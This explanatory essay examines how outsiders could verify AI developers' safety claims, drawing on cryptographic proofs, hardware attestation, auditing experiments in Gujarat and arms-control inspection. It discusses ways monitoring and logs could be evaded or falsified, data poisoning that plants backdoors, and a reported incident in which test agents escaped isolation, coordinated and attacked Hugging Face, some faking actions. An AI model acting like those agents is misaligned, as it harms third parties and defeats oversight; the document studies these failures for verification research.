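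Sable's whole-number version agrees with the original model's top choice at only 86.3% of positions, so a developer that adopted it would be running a somewhat different monitor. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Solberg intends the system for open models and for auditors who can handle proofs of 106 to 477 megabytes.

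A start-up called Attestable also claims to have made zero-knowledge proofs practical for language models. Its figures deserve more caution. The company labels them alpha results from a single chip, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, and Infobae reports that Attestable has not published its code.

### Letting the chip testify

Hardware attestation avoids most of this overhead by relying on the chip. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software it loads. It signs that fingerprint together with a random number the checker has just sent, so the developer can't replay an old answer. The checker tests the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

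The machine's chip needs a feature called secure boot, which makes it run only approved system software. If that software includes the logging program, a valid signature shows that the machine started with logging in place. A related feature, confidential computing, isolates a program so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter its data. A checker could then run secret tests on a secret model and learn only whether it passed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, reports that the UK's AISI used such features in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools.

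Anthropic has also described tools that let a server read encrypted data only if it proves that it is trustworthy. Anthropic wants to use them to protect its model weights from theft and to show that it keeps users' data private. The same tools could support a claim about monitoring, but an outsider would need the right to request the signatures and compare them.

Attestation protects a customer from a remote hacker better than it protects a checker from the developer, because the developer has the chips in its own building. *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that current systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. A developer that extracted the signing key could sign anything. The RAND paper also predicts that attackers could break current versions. The checker also has to rely on the chip's designer and manufacturer, and on how they protect the keys.

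According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, confidential computing is typically not yet practical for training or running the most powerful models at scale, because their weights take up several terabytes of memory. By comparison, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that FlashProve used, with 4 bits per parameter, is about 200 gigabytes.

Even so, the participants thought that proving which version of a model is running was both feasible and commercially useful. An auditor could then tell whether a company had changed the model after the evaluation. AISI could not properly test the launch version of GPT-5.5, and such a proof could have shown the public whether the tested and released weights were the same. It would also have had to cover the filters around the model to provide any evidence about the safeguards.

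### What a valid proof leaves open

A commitment can show that a log hasn't been changed since the commitment was made, but not that the log was accurate in the first place. If the logging program never recorded what an agent did on the internet, the fingerprint will still match even though the record is wrong. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* for programs that fetch data from the web. The right tools can prove that a report of rain in New York came from a particular site, but not that the report is true.

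Recomputation catches some false log entries, because a made-up output won't match what the model produces. It can't reconstruct events outside the model, such as what a website returned or whether an employee read an alert. For those, the checker has to compare the logs with a separate record, or ask the employee.

The cryptographic checks also do not cover computers that the developer never mentioned. Suppose the research team rents extra machines from a cloud company and runs its agents there. The claim that every run is monitored would then be false, even though every proof about the developer's own data centres would still be valid.

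The RAND paper builds its framework around this difference between declared and undeclared computing. It divides the checker's work into four tasks:

- confirm that the declared work happened as described;
- confirm that the declared work followed the rules;
- confirm that the known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- confirm that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

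Commitments, recomputation and proofs of a model's output mostly help with the first two tasks. A developer that wants to cheat will do so wherever the checker is weakest. If a checker had a 95% chance of catching a violation in three of the tasks and a 20% chance in the fourth, the developer would face a roughly 20% chance of being caught. Spending more on proofs about declared runs would not change that chance.

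The paper then sets out six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks by itself.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
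| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, while a secure cluster re-runs samples | Unsolved technical problems, and sensors that someone has to make and install |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Investigators look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
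| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Third parties can't easily confirm the findings |

The three layers that rely on people can reveal undeclared computers even when investigators don't know where to look. An engineer who set up the rented machines can tell an investigator about them, while a proof about the main data centre would not reveal them. The technical layers only work on chips that have already been found. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends following AI chips through their narrow supply chain as a more promising approach than searching for secret buildings. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none left.

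These methods are designed for large operations. RAND's framework covers the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly because sampling and rough measurement may fail to distinguish small violations from noise. One team's agents might run on a few dozen chips, and their power use might fall within a meter's margin of error. According to the paper, chip features and network taps might also work for small operations, but sensors, interviews and whistleblowers probably would not. A developer's promise about "every" run is therefore harder to verify than a treaty limit on giant training runs, even though it sounds more modest.

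A developer can follow a verified procedure and still be unsafe. A proof can show that the approved monitor read every log, but the monitor may be easy to fool, as METR's researcher found at Anthropic. The RAND paper makes a similar point about rules such as a cap on the computing used to train a model. A checker can confirm that the developer kept to the cap, but somebody else has to work out whether models under it are safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that the science of testing models is still young, so even an authentic test result may be weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

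### Why open models are not like open software

Even publishing everything may not make these techniques unnecessary. Some developers release a model's weights, and a few, such as the research institute Ai2 with its OLMo models, also release the training data and the code that turned the data into the model. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) reject the usual analogy with open-source software, where anyone can read the code and look for malicious parts.

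If the developer of open-source software has arranged for reproducible builds, a user can compile the published code and get exactly the program that the developer distributed. This confirms that the program came from code that people can read. Large models can't be checked this way. Training is not deterministic, so repeating it with the same data and code gives different weights, and very few organisations could afford to repeat it anyway. Users can check that they downloaded the right weights, but they can't confirm that the published data produced them.

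The data are also too vast to inspect thoroughly, and a few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. The weights can't be read the way code can. So even users of a fully open model have to trust its developer about how it was made.

Zingg and colleagues find that none of the several proposals for closing this gap is ready for the largest models. Proof-of-learning, in which the developer keeps intermediate versions of the model as evidence of training, is not robust enough against cheating. Verifiable training has worked on models of about 1 billion parameters but places heavy demands on the verifier. Attested training, which uses secure hardware, works only for small models and for fine-tuning, and it requires trusting the hardware maker instead of the developer.

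They consider zero-knowledge proofs of training too computationally demanding. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), published in the same month, reduces the computation needed, but not enough to change that conclusion. It tests models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters on challenges of 512 tokens. The proof for one challenge takes from 15.7 seconds for the smallest model to 130.6 seconds for the largest, so 300 challenges would take about 11 hours at the largest size. That might expose a developer that faked 1% of its training, but it would almost certainly miss a handful of undisclosed documents, because they would corrupt a far smaller share.

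The threat of discovery does less to keep AI developers honest than it does for software developers. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge the argument that openness raises the risk of getting caught, but warn of a false sense of security. Their account of backdoors gives a stronger reason for doubt. Developers collect much of their data from public websites, where anyone could have planted the poisoned documents, so a developer could plausibly blame a stranger if someone found the backdoor.

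Open weights are still useful evidence. Anyone can test the model for as long as they like, and the developer can't withdraw access after an embarrassing result. Anyone can also compute the fingerprint that Sable uses, so a hosting company's customer could check whether the company is serving the whole-number version of the published model. But open weights can't support claims about a company's conduct. Even if a developer published every model it has, outsiders would not know whether anyone monitors the agents in its offices.

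### What a checker could use now

The largest developers can already use commitments, as Anthropic's signing of its internal token traffic suggests. Sampling is also ready for use wherever the developer opens the logs. Recomputation works if the developer has made its systems repeatable and the checker can use the weights. Commercial chips offer attestation, but not in a form that would stop a determined owner from defeating it. Proofs of a model's output work for short texts, even from a model as large as Llama 4 Maverick, but they take too much computation to produce for every reply, so they are better suited to occasional spot checks.

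Verifying everything that happens in a data centre remains a proposal. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. Their scheme needs special verification hardware in the data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and can use for confidential calculations. Their estimate rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread the training of a model over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. The RAND paper predicts that cheats could get around its chip, tap and sensor layers until research has made substantial progress. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives a first outline of a complete system and invites readers to look for ways to defeat it on paper before anyone tests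 it in a laboratory.

Low-technology methods can start sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that governments could begin physical inspections immediately if they had access to the data centres. For the monitoring claim, a developer could send the checker a fingerprint of its logs every night. The checker could choose 300 random moments of machine time each month and visit the data centre to compare the logs with power readings and the number of chips. It could also interview the engineers who rent outside machines. These checks would probably catch a developer that left 1% of its machine time unmonitored, but they would probably miss one team running a few agents on somebody else's computers, unless an engineer mentioned it.

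## Why the checker has to be trusted, and how far

Few people will compare a developer's logs with its power readings. A hospital buying an AI system, or a legislator deciding how to regulate one, will read a short summary by the checker who made the comparison. They will then be trusting the checker, rather than the developer, that every agent run is monitored. The checker may want the developer's business next year, or may lack the skill to notice unmonitored machines.

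### Who checks the checker?

The hospital could ask a second checker to examine the first one's work, but it would then have to trust the second. Adding a third would raise the same problem, and so would every checker after that, which makes this a regress. Any real chain of checkers ends somewhere, so defenders of the trust assumption are right that the hospital has to trust the last one.

But several checkers can make a wrong verdict much less likely, even if none of them is fully reliable. Suppose the developer has broken its promise, and each of three auditors has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three clear it is 0.8%. The hospital needs only one of them to be honest and competent, and doesn't need to know which. But if the auditors all work from the same logs, and there is a 5% chance that the developer has falsified them undetectably,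 the chance of a wrong verdict stays above 5% however many auditors the developer lets in.

It helps if the checkers answer to people with opposed interests, such as the developer and its insurer, because those people are less likely to gain from the same lie. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

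A second checker can also repeat a random sample of the first one's work. If it rechecks 20% of an auditor's reports, an auditor who files ten false ones has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. If a false report earns the auditor $1,000, the penalty for getting caught has to exceed $5,000 to make lying unprofitable. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and then sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could have a developer leave a few harmless runs unmonitored and see whether the auditor finds them. That would test the auditor without a second auditor, provided nobody at the developer revealed the test.

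Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful even when nobody repeats the work, but only about mistakes that are likely to be discovered. An auditor who misses a run may be sued if the run causes a disaster, but the mistake will probably go unnoticed if the run does no harm. Publishing the method lets other experts find flaws in the procedure, though not in data they can't see.

Outsiders need to trust a checker least when anyone can rerun the check. A customer can use a FlashProve proof to verify which model produced a reply without relying on an auditor, and other people can examine the mathematics and software behind the proof. But such proofs cover little of what outsiders want to know about a developer.

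With any of these arrangements, a developer's false claim survives only if the checkers miss it or join in. But a check can still do harm if readers rely on it too much. A hospital that distrusts the developer might keep its own safeguards, then drop them after seeing a worthless certificate. So whether moving trust to a checker also reduces the amount of trust needed depends on how often the checker is wrong. Unusually good figures on this come from India.

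### The auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute a lot. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

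Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audit system produced unreliable information, although its rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

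The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit;
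- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare, for both systems, what auditors reported about a plant with what the colleges measured there.

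Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles in chimney gas, while the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would pass without looking too good.

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old system | New system |
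|---|---|---|
| As auditors reported them | 73% | 39% |
| As the colleges measured them | 19% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the remaining gap in the table shows that it did not end them. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so better auditors taking the new jobs can't explain the improvement.

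The plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty plants had a large effect on the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated drop shrank to 0.11, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

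The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Duflo and colleagues link this to how penalties were applied. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed what plants did mainly where high readings were likely to lead to severe penalties.

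The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Two years may also be too short to judge the new system, because the colleges could in time start colluding with the auditors. And each year roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit, a problem that making auditors more honest did not address.

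The results convinced the regulator to act. According to 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations and supported the study, the regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with the 2015 reform.

Under the old system, the regulator trusted the auditors instead of the plants and gained very little. Under the new one, it still had to trust the auditors, the colleges and the people who assigned auditors to plants, but it received far fewer false reports. This is good evidence that relying on a checker can reduce how much trust is needed, and that whether it does depends on the terms on which the checker works.

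### What carries over to AI developers

AI assessors have a similar conflict of interest, though money is not always the cause. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens to run them. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR next time. A central fund like Gujarat's would remove that threat only if assessors also had a right of access that did not depend on the developer's goodwill.

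Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI developers than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of similar plants. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and few outside teams can assess them, so there may be only two or three assessors to draw from. An assessor also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client is costly, as in financial auditing.

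Re-checks carry over well to some claims about AI and badly to others. An engineering college could return to the same chimney ten days later, use the same kind of instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. A second checker could similarly repeat the first one's count of unmonitored machine time, especially if the developer had committed to its logs beforehand. But if one assessor judges that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer and another disagrees, no instrument can show who is right. An accuracy bonus would then reward assessors for agreeing with whoever did the re-check.

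The effect on pollution may not carry over to AI developers, because the Gujarat regulator could already cut off a plant's electricity and often did. Making audits of AI developers more honest might change little if nobody acts on a bad result.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information alone can't justify trust in leading AI companies, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want outside auditors with deep access to check the companies' claims. To show readers how much an audit can establish, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

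| Level | What auditors examine | What auditors still take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system, usually for a few weeks, with some internal documents and staff interviews | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, for months, including samples of logs and repeats of some internal tests | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
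| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision, over several years, with full access to all models and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, continuously, with tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or knows of a hidden flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

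If a developer claims to monitor every agent run, AAL-1 auditors could read its monitoring policy, ask staff about it and notice glaring gaps in the documents. AAL-2 auditors could compare the policy with sampled logs and catch a careless team, but only if that team was in the sample. AAL-3 auditors could account for the developer's computing power and find undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, but they might still miss a few agents running on a few dozen chips. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect relatively small hidden jobs only at AAL-4.

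They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by mid-2026 with enough investment. They were unsure about the two higher levels, but thought these might be ready during 2027 if serious investment began soon. At both levels they recommend for now, auditors assume that the company is not deliberately deceiving them. This supports the weak form of the trust assumption. It also means that an AAL-2 certificate should reassure someone who worries about sloppiness much more than someone who suspects fraud.

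The levels mainly describe how far auditors depend on the developer, but the public also depends on the auditors, so Brundage and colleagues set stricter independence rules at higher levels. At AAL-1, auditors disclose their conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they also wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer pays them, and an oversight body reads their unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself.

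The group also wants an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the non-profit body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This adds another checker that has to be trusted, but probably a useful one. Unlike a hospital reading one summary, a body that sees many audits can compare them and notice an auditor who never finds anything wrong.

An honest and skilled auditor can still mislead readers by answering a narrower question than the one they care about. The auditor might correctly find that a company controls its main product well without looking at a riskier model that only its researchers use. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and give it as their main reason for auditing whole companies instead of single systems.

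### Honesty and competence in the Hugging Face investigation

The problem with Gujarat's auditors was mostly dishonesty. They knew how to measure pollution, and reported it much more accurately once they no longer profited from lying. An honest checker who can't understand the evidence needs time, expertise or better tools, and changing who pays the fee doesn't provide them.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

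The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. A person reading at an ordinary speed needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens of English. Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

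The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked what they could by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's own model, and other copies of it made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were relying on one of the models they were investigating.

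METR gave three reasons to doubt the results. First, the analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. For example, they left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Second, the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face repository but did not make clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive. Third, the analysis agents might have lied. The investigators noticed no case of this but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

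Better incentives for METR would not have solved any of these problems, but more time and data clearly helped. The original plan was for a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a much broader set for the third visit, and they revised their report substantially. If they had stopped after the first visit, their report would have been considerably less accurate, even though they would have been just as honest.

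The investigators also tested how complete the evidence was by trying to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts lacked small parts. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked. Every fake the investigators found was an obvious small test, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

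The terms of the investigation also gave reason to worry about its independence. OpenAI and METR set the questions together, but OpenAI chose the dates to cover and could redact any non-public information. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important except where noted in the report. The investigators took no payment, but they admitted worrying that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their substantive conclusions.

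A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral party with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The complaint is fair about what the investigators could not examine, including OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. It gives less reason to doubt what they found, much of which was embarrassing for OpenAI.

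Readers of the report still have to trust that OpenAI handed over genuine transcripts, that the investigators described them honestly, and that GPT-5.6 Sol summarised them fairly. They can check one point against an account from Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, whose interests differ from OpenAI's. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that time. If OpenAI had invented a different ending, it would have contradicted Hugging Face's account.

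No such outside record exists for the agents' motives or for how well they worked together. For both, the investigators relied on anecdotes that the analysis agents had selected, and warned that these might be too charitable or make the coordination look more impressive than it was. Those parts of the report are therefore less reliable than the basic account of the attack. METR published its methods, but nobody can repeat the analysis without the transcripts. OpenAI could let a second team study the same transcripts with another company's model. If both teams reached the same conclusions about motives, readers would have less reason to attribute those conclusions to the quirks or loyalties of GPT-5.6 Sol.

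## What a checker has to see, and what secrecy costs

If a second team studied the Hugging Face transcripts with another company's model, one of OpenAI's competitors would be processing records from inside OpenAI. Those transcripts came from a hacking test. The logs of ordinary research agents would reveal more, because they show which experiments a developer is running and which ones work. A developer that opens its logs to prove that it monitors every run therefore also shows the checker its research. The checker still has no right to give orders, but it may know how to copy the developer's methods or break into its systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that even inspectors who enter a data centre only to confirm how much computing power it holds could learn what security systems it uses.

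### Why arms control is rare

States have faced the same problem with weapons. Two states that arm against each other could negotiate the same outcome and save the money, yet they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states refuse because the inspectors would learn too much about other things.

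The model has an inspecting state and a state that might arm. In each round, the inspecting state either offers a division of what the two are disputing or takes a costly step, such as war, sanctions or building more weapons of its own. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer, then whether to arm in secret. Opening up makes secret arming easier to detect, but it can also improve the inspecting state's chances in a war.

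A deal has to meet two requirements. The first, the transparency requirement, is that cheating must not pay. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the inspecting state can offer for compliance, G is what the new weapons would be worth to a state that cheats, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheating state expects to lose, since everyone notices the weapons once they exist, and the right side is its incentive to cheat.

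Suppose λ is 10%, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 10. The temptation is then 4, and monitoring has to catch at least a third of unfinished attempts. If λ rises to 20%, monitoring has to catch about 88% of them, so a modest increase in how quickly a state can arm can make a deal much harder to monitor.

The second, or security, requirement is that the inspecting state must do better by keeping the deal than by exploiting what it has learned. This limits how open the inspected state can be. If the maximum detection rate in the first example is 50%, any rate between a third and a half will work. If inspections reveal so much that the maximum is 25%, no level of monitoring satisfies both sides.

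The model implies that the obstacle to a deal is the other information inspectors learn while checking compliance. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect.

### Palaces, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the model on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

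| What monitoring requires | Prediction | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Spies or satellites can see enough | A deal without inspections | Limits on large warships in the 1920s and 1930s; limits on missile launchers in SALT I |
| Inspections, which reveal little else | A deal with inspections | The 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles |
| Inspections, which reveal too much | No deal | Air and land forces between the wars; a proposed missile freeze in 1964; Iraq |

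Inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office guarded him, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, mostly at sites like these.

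American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. They reasoned like Milgrom's sceptical buyer, who assumes the worst when a seller stays silent, and they were wrong because Iraq had another reason for keeping inspectors out. A developer that refuses a check may also have a reason other than hiding a problem.

Between the world wars, large warships took years to build, usually in the open, so the British Admiralty saw no need for inspectors to count them. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory making civilian planes could switch to bombers. Limits on air forces would have required inspections inside each country, and Britain resisted inspection. It feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down, and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

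In the INF Treaty negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related facility at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. One Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a similar-looking permitted one. The two sides eventually agreed that inspectors would monitor missiles leaving the factory with a sensor that could identify the banned type without revealing the design of the other. Arms controllers call this managed access. The host may hide anything irrelevant to the inspectors' question, but must give them some other way to answer it.

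These cases are good evidence that fear of inspection blocked several agreements, but weaker evidence that it explains why arms control is rare in general. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and judged how serious the trade-off was largely from what officials wrote and said, and officials can exaggerate. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The Soviet Union had another reason to reject the 1964 freeze, which would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. The arms races in the study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending safer inspections would have prevented.

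When an AI developer says that a check would expose its secrets, the Soviet example is a reason to ask whether those secrets would help a rival or only embarrass management. The answer will often depend on what the checker wants to see. Counting chips reveals fairly little about research, but a checker who reads agent logs for evidence of monitoring will also learn a great deal about the research, because the trade secrets are in the same files.

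### Checkers who keep secrets

It also matters who does the checking, because a rival could use a developer's methods at once, while an auditor that builds no models has less use for them. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying. Both sides would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that neither side could infiltrate it, as the CIA infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq.

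METR has published an outline of how it guards developers' secrets. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. Staff must not even confirm that METR lacks access to a model, since that would help an outsider work out which models it can access. New employees practise answering awkward questions.

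These precautions make it safer for a developer to give METR access, but they also limit what the public learns. METR asks its staff to base comments about developers on public information and, outside official communications, to avoid blanket statements, such as saying that no company is close to a particular capability. So the people best placed to correct a company's misleading claim may have to keep quiet.

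### A warhead test that reveals nothing

A better solution would be a check that never gives the checker the secret. Physicists have worked on this because a future disarmament treaty might require inspectors to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real nuclear warhead. An image of the inside would help confirm this, but it would also reveal the design. Engineers have proposed having a computer analyse the image and show only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such a machine is hard to trust, because the warhead's owner has to be sure that it leaks nothing and the inspector has to be sure that the owner hasn't rigged it.

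They illustrate their alternative with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. Within each pair, both buckets hold the same large, random number of marbles. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them to make sure Alice isn't cheating. Alice then empties one bag into one bucket of the last pair and the other bag into the other bucket, and Bob counts again. If the two buckets hold the same number, the bags did too. But Bob doesn't know how many marbles were in the buckets to begin with, so he can't work out how many came from the bags.

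In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the three adapted the idea to neutron detectors and tested it in computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe how an inspection could work:

1. The inspector chooses a reference warhead, for example from a missile on active duty. The owner declares that the other items are identical to it.
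2. The two sides agree on a final count for every detector. The detectors contain a material in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. Suppose the agreed count is 1,000.
3. In private, the owner preloads the detectors with a negative of the reference warhead's image. At a point where the warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 600 bubbles, the owner puts in 400.
4. The inspector decides at random which set of preloaded detectors to use with which item, including the reference warhead.
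5. The owner fires neutrons through each item, while both sides measure the beam. A genuine warhead adds the missing 600 bubbles at that point, and every detector ends at about 1,000.

The inspector sees a blank image with some random noise, and could have predicted it without any test. A fake would let through a different number of neutrons in at least some places, and the detectors there would end above or below 1,000.

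The owner could try to cheat by preparing a negative that matches a fake. But the inspector might use that negative on the reference warhead, which would reveal the mismatch. With one fake and one real warhead, the owner has about an even chance of going undetected in one round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95% after five rounds.

Philippe and colleagues also tried the method with real detectors, on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. When the arrangement matched the reference, the result was flat. The test clearly detected a mirrored arrangement, an extra steel cube and a missing one. It was less decisive when they replaced a steel cube with an aluminium one, because noise alone would produce a result like that about 1.3% of the time. They used one beam energy and one angle, and no nuclear material.

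Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, found two serious problems with the test, which they describe in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. First, it shows only that the items are the same, and they could all be empty containers. The inspector therefore needs a reference warhead known to be real, and somebody has to guard it between inspections. Second, the test can reveal the secret if something goes wrong. A slightly misaligned warhead would produce visible edges in the image, and if the beam never came on, the detectors would display the whole negative. The group suggests mixing the counts from all the detectors so that nobody can tell which detector each came from, though even the mixed counts might reveal something.

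Princeton University (2016) listed how to confirm that a warhead is genuine as an open question. A later paper, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, reports that researchers have still not fully worked out an optimal method. Even so, under the proposal the inspector has to trust only that the reference warhead is real, rather than the owner's word about each item. A warhead from an active missile is a sensible reference, because a state that armed its missiles with dummies would be risking its own defence.

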